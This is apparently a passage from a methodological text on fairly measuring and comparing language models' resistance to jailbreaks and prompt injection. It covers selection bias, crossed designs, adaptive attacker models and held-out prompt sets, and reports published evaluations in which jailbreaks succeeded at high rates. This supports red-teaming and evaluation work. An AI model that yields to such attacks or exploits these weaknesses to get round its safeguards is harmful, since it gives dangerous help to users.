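Selecting requests by how a model responded to them creates a different bias. Jordan kept a door-in-the-face item only if Opus 5 had refused it at least once in four direct attempts. If an item's true compliance rate is *c*, its expected rate in those four attempts, given at least one refusal, is

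$$\frac{c-c^4}{1-c^4}.$$

For an item that Opus answers 90% of the time, this is 71%. If Jordan had used the screening responses as the baseline, a conversation history with no effect would have appeared to raise compliance on this item by 19 points. Jordan avoided this error by measuring the direct rate again.

Even with a fresh baseline, the items aren't neutral between models, because Jordan chose ones that Opus 5 sometimes refuses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which generated most of the items, complied with 58.8% of direct requests, compared with 29.3% for Opus 5, but this doesn't show that Sol is generally more compliant. Items chosen from Sol's refusals might produce the opposite order. Changes from each model's own baseline are easier to compare, but Sol was already at its ceiling on 26 of the 60 items, so its compliance on those could not rise. A tester can avoid selection bias by choosing requests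 without looking at any model's responses, or can collect equal numbers from each model's refusals and report the results by source.

The choice of jailbreaks can introduce the same bias. Suppose a tester tries 20 jailbreaks on 50 requests and each has a true success rate of 30%. If their results are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 42% on average, by chance. That jailbreak's expected rate on new requests is still 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish rates on the requests used to develop or select a jailbreak from rates on new ones.

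Attacks can also be specific to the model they were developed on. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material that the target reads. In an early training run, it developed attacks on nine models, and the researchers then tried the attacks found on each model against the other eight. Attacks that succeeded on one model did not always succeed on the others. A test built from attacks on one model can therefore make that model look worse than an equally vulnerable one.

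### The same prompts or the same attacker

Suppose a tester develops 100 attacks on model A and 100 on model B, then sends all 200 to both models. The table shows illustrative success rates.

| Attacks developed on | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 25% |
| Model B | 30% | 55% |

A fixed test containing only the first set would make A look far more vulnerable than B, while the second set would reverse the order. Combining the two sets gives attack success rates of 45% for A and 40% for B. An attacker who develops new attacks for each model would succeed 60% of the time against A and 55% against B.

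With a shared fixed set, every model receives the same prompts, so the tester can compare responses prompt by prompt. However, the prompts may suit some models better than others, and one developer may have trained on them while another has not.

With a shared adaptive procedure, the tester uses the same attacker, instructions, target access, attempt budget and stopping rule for every model, but the prompts differ between models. The results therefore show how well each model resists that attacker, not which model responds more safely to the same text. Each complete campaign counts as one trial, so reaching the same precision as a fixed test can require many more messages.

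An attacker can succeed much more often by adapting to a target's responses than by making repeated independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacking model a set number of queries to a target, and the attacker succeeded more often when it could build on earlier responses than when it started each attempt afresh. This advantage grew with the number of queries. A target model's results on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor guide to how it would fare against a persistent attacker who learns from its responses.

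Using the same attacker for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against one fixed model became better at attacking it but worse at attacking others. The final GPT-Red attacker trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5. If it succeeded less often against another company's model, that model might be more robust, or GPT-Red might just be less well trained to exploit its weaknesses.

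A tester can combine the two approaches by running equal campaigns against every model and then sending the final attack from each campaign to all the models. The set should include failed attacks, because keeping only successes would favour models that were hard to attack in the first stage. Each attack also needs a new response from the model on which it was developed. Otherwise that model's success rate would be based on the responses that guided the search, while the other models' rates would be based on new ones.

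### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model receives every request under every condition. Suppose a tester has 300 audited requests and 60 jailbreak prefixes sampled from a stated distribution. The test could run as follows:

1. Send each request without a prefix.
2. Send it again after a neutral text of the same length as one of its jailbreak prefixes.
3. Send it with five of the jailbreak prefixes, assigned at random so that each of the 60 appears with 25 requests.
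4. Repeat the same 2,100 inputs with every model, using comparable decoder settings.
5. Judge the responses without showing the judge which model or condition they came from.

The neutral texts should vary too, because a single text might have an unusual effect. The table gives illustrative harmful-response rates for two models.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 2% | 6% |
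| Neutral prefix | 1% | 6% |
| Sampled jailbreak prefixes | 25% | 18% |

For each model, the total effect of the jailbreak prefixes separates into two parts:

$$r_J-r_0=(r_N-r_0)+(r_J-r_N).$$

Here *r*₀, *r*<sub>N</sub> and *r*<sub>J</sub> are the rates with no prefix, a neutral prefix and a jailbreak prefix. For model A, adding neutral text lowers the rate by 1 point and replacing that text with a jailbreak raises it by 24, for a total effect of 23 points. The tester should still report the rate with no prefix, since neutral text can itself change a model's behaviour. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless opening question lowered compliance for all nine models.

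To compare the models under one condition, the tester takes the difference on each request and averages it:

$$\Delta_{AB}(c)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_{Ai}(c)-Y_{Bi}(c)\bigr].$$

*Y*<sub>Ai</sub>(*c*) is 1 if model A fails, meaning it gives a harmful response, on request *i* under condition *c*, and 0 otherwise. With no prefix, A fails on six of the 300 requests and B on 18, so the difference (A minus B) is −4 percentage points. If both models fail on four of the same requests, the approximate 95% interval is −6.6 to −1.4. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 300 requests, the interval would be wider, from −7.1 to −0.9. Under jailbreak, the tester first averages the five results for each request. The margin of error then has to allow for the choice of both requests and prefixes, for example by resampling both.

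The design also shows whether jailbreaks affect one model more than the other. In the example, they raise A's rate by 23 points and B's by 12, a difference of 11 points. In Jordan's experiment, a larger first request raised Opus 5's compliance and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The paired difference between the two effects was 59.5 points (95% interval 47.5 to 71.7), and it was positive on 50 of the 60 items and negative on one. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this consistent, but the result applies only to this kind of request.

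Readers can combine the separate rates using weights that suit their own setting:

$$R=w_0r_0+w_Nr_N+w_Jr_J,\qquad w_0+w_N+w_J=1.$$

As in the earlier example with insertion probabilities, the ranking can depend on the weights. Model A has the lower combined rate if 1% of harmful requests carry a jailbreak, but model B does if 60% carry one. A model with the lower rate under every condition also has the lower combined rate, whatever the weights. Categories of request can be weighted in the same way, provided that the requests and prefixes tested within each group resemble those in use.

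Adding the same jailbreak prefixes to harmless questions with known answers would help explain why a model becomes less harmful under jailbreak. If the model still answers these questions correctly, it has probably detected and refused the harmful ones. If it gets them wrong, the jailbreak may have made the requests hard to parse. This test could help explain why three models in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark had lower harmful-response rates under attack.

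A test should count blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model, as Jordan did, because a change in wording or context may affect only one of them. A closed model usually comes with a provider filter, but an open-weight model run on the tester's own computers has none, so comparing the two may mean comparing a complete service with a model alone.

Providers can change a model without changing its name. Eight of Jordan's nine models were not fixed versions, so the results describe those services as they were in August 2026. Running all models and conditions in mixed order over the same period stops such a change from being mistaken for an effect of one condition.

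### How published comparisons report jailbreaks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

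Modest judge error or chance can't explain a gap this large. Using DeepSeek's most secure model also made the comparison more favourable to DeepSeek. But NIST's summary gives no rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so readers can't tell how much of the 86-point gap would exist without the jailbreak. It also gives a single figure for the US models, which hides any differences between them. Finally, developers are likely to know about a common technique, so the result may partly reflect which developers had trained their models against it. A less familiar jailbreak could produce a different gap.

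Only some of CAISI's later evaluations cover safeguards. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but reports no jailbreak rate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed, and finds that the safeguards allow the model to help develop software exploits as an agent.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A jailbreak can hardly raise the success rate for requests that a model already accepts. If a report gave only the rate under jailbreak for such requests, readers might wrongly attribute the model's compliance to the jailbreak rather than to the lack of an effective safeguard.

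FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek V4 Pro found the opposite pattern. The model blocked every direct harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. With jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One public jailbreak developed for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Testing both conditions showed that the model's good performance on direct requests did not protect it against these attacks.

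The MLCommons benchmark also reports results with and without jailbreaks, but in its tests DeepSeek V4 Pro gave fewer harmful responses with them. The two results are compatible because the tests estimate different quantities, though both describe their results as "under jailbreak". MLCommons averaged over several kinds of jailbreak and eleven hazard categories, while *Security Stress Test* concentrated on high-risk subjects and attacks that worked well. Reporting the rate for each jailbreak separately would show whether one of them nearly always works, which the average doesn't show.

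*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models with automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.86% to 92.78%, two to ten times the single-turn rates. These ratios combine the effect of conversation history with any extra opportunities a multi-turn attacker has to succeed or adapt. A ratio also depends heavily on the starting rate. A tenfold increase from 3% to 30% adds 27 harmful responses per hundred attempts, fewer than the 45 added by a twofold increase from 45% to 90%.

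Developers' reports often leave out the counts that readers need to check a rate. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents described how strongly results from related prompts depended on each other. Kaur proposes a reporting template that lists, separately for each model and harm category, both counts, the unit of trial, the number of responses per prompt and the success rate on kinds of attack held out from development.

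### Held-out and refreshed prompts

Kaur argues that public test sets inevitably lose value as developers adapt to them, and recommends that independent bodies keep private sets under controlled access. CAISI's capability evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can affect a comparison. The model was about as capable as leading US models released roughly two months earlier on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's tests it was similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them for their results.

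DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private software test by CAISI, 16 points behind Opus. The larger gap on the private test doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public benchmarks. PortBench measures a different skill, porting tools between programming languages, and V4 Pro could be worse at it.

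A clearer test is to split one pool of requests at random, publish one half and keep the other private. A model that has seen neither half has the same expected rate of harmful responses on both. Suppose a later version gives harmful responses to 2% of 300 public requests and 9% of 300 private ones. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The private rate is then the better estimate for new requests from the same pool. It doesn't cover new kinds of request, because a random split gives both halves the same kinds.

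Private prompts may not stay private once testing begins. CAISI notes that some tasks in the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark, may have reached a limited number of outside parties. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the prompts to its provider. CAISI ran DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro on cloud hardware it controlled, so it did not have to send DeepSeek the prompts. If providers can keep and train on the prompts they receive, a private set used for several years may be more likely to end up in the training data of closed models than of open ones.

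Replacing the prompts regularly limits this problem but makes results harder to compare over time. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it used an expanded set of questions about political censorship and warned readers not to compare the scores directly with those in its earlier DeepSeek report. But it also included results for two DeepSeek R1 models on the new questions, so readers could compare Kimi with them.

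When a jailbreak benchmark adopts a new prompt set, it can run several earlier models on both the old and new sets. If attack success rates rise by similar amounts for all the models, the new set is probably harder to resist. If the models' order changes, the new set favours different models, and no single adjustment can make the two sets comparable. The order may change if the new prompts come from attacks that people recently found on the most popular models, because those attacks will probably work best on those models.

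Tests can also use whole types of attack that were held out of training. To evaluate GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept all agentic coding tasks, and one dataset from each broad area of use, out of training. The model's defense success rate on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. When GPT-Red attacked the model afresh in a separate exercise, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The model also resisted every attack in a human-written collection from 2025.

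These results look very different partly because the first tests deliberately include attacks that had worked well before. The rate below 4% also doesn't allow a neutral comparison with other companies' models, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. The human-written attacks are a more independent check, but they can't distinguish between two models that resist all of them. For that, testers would need harder attacks that neither developer had used in training.
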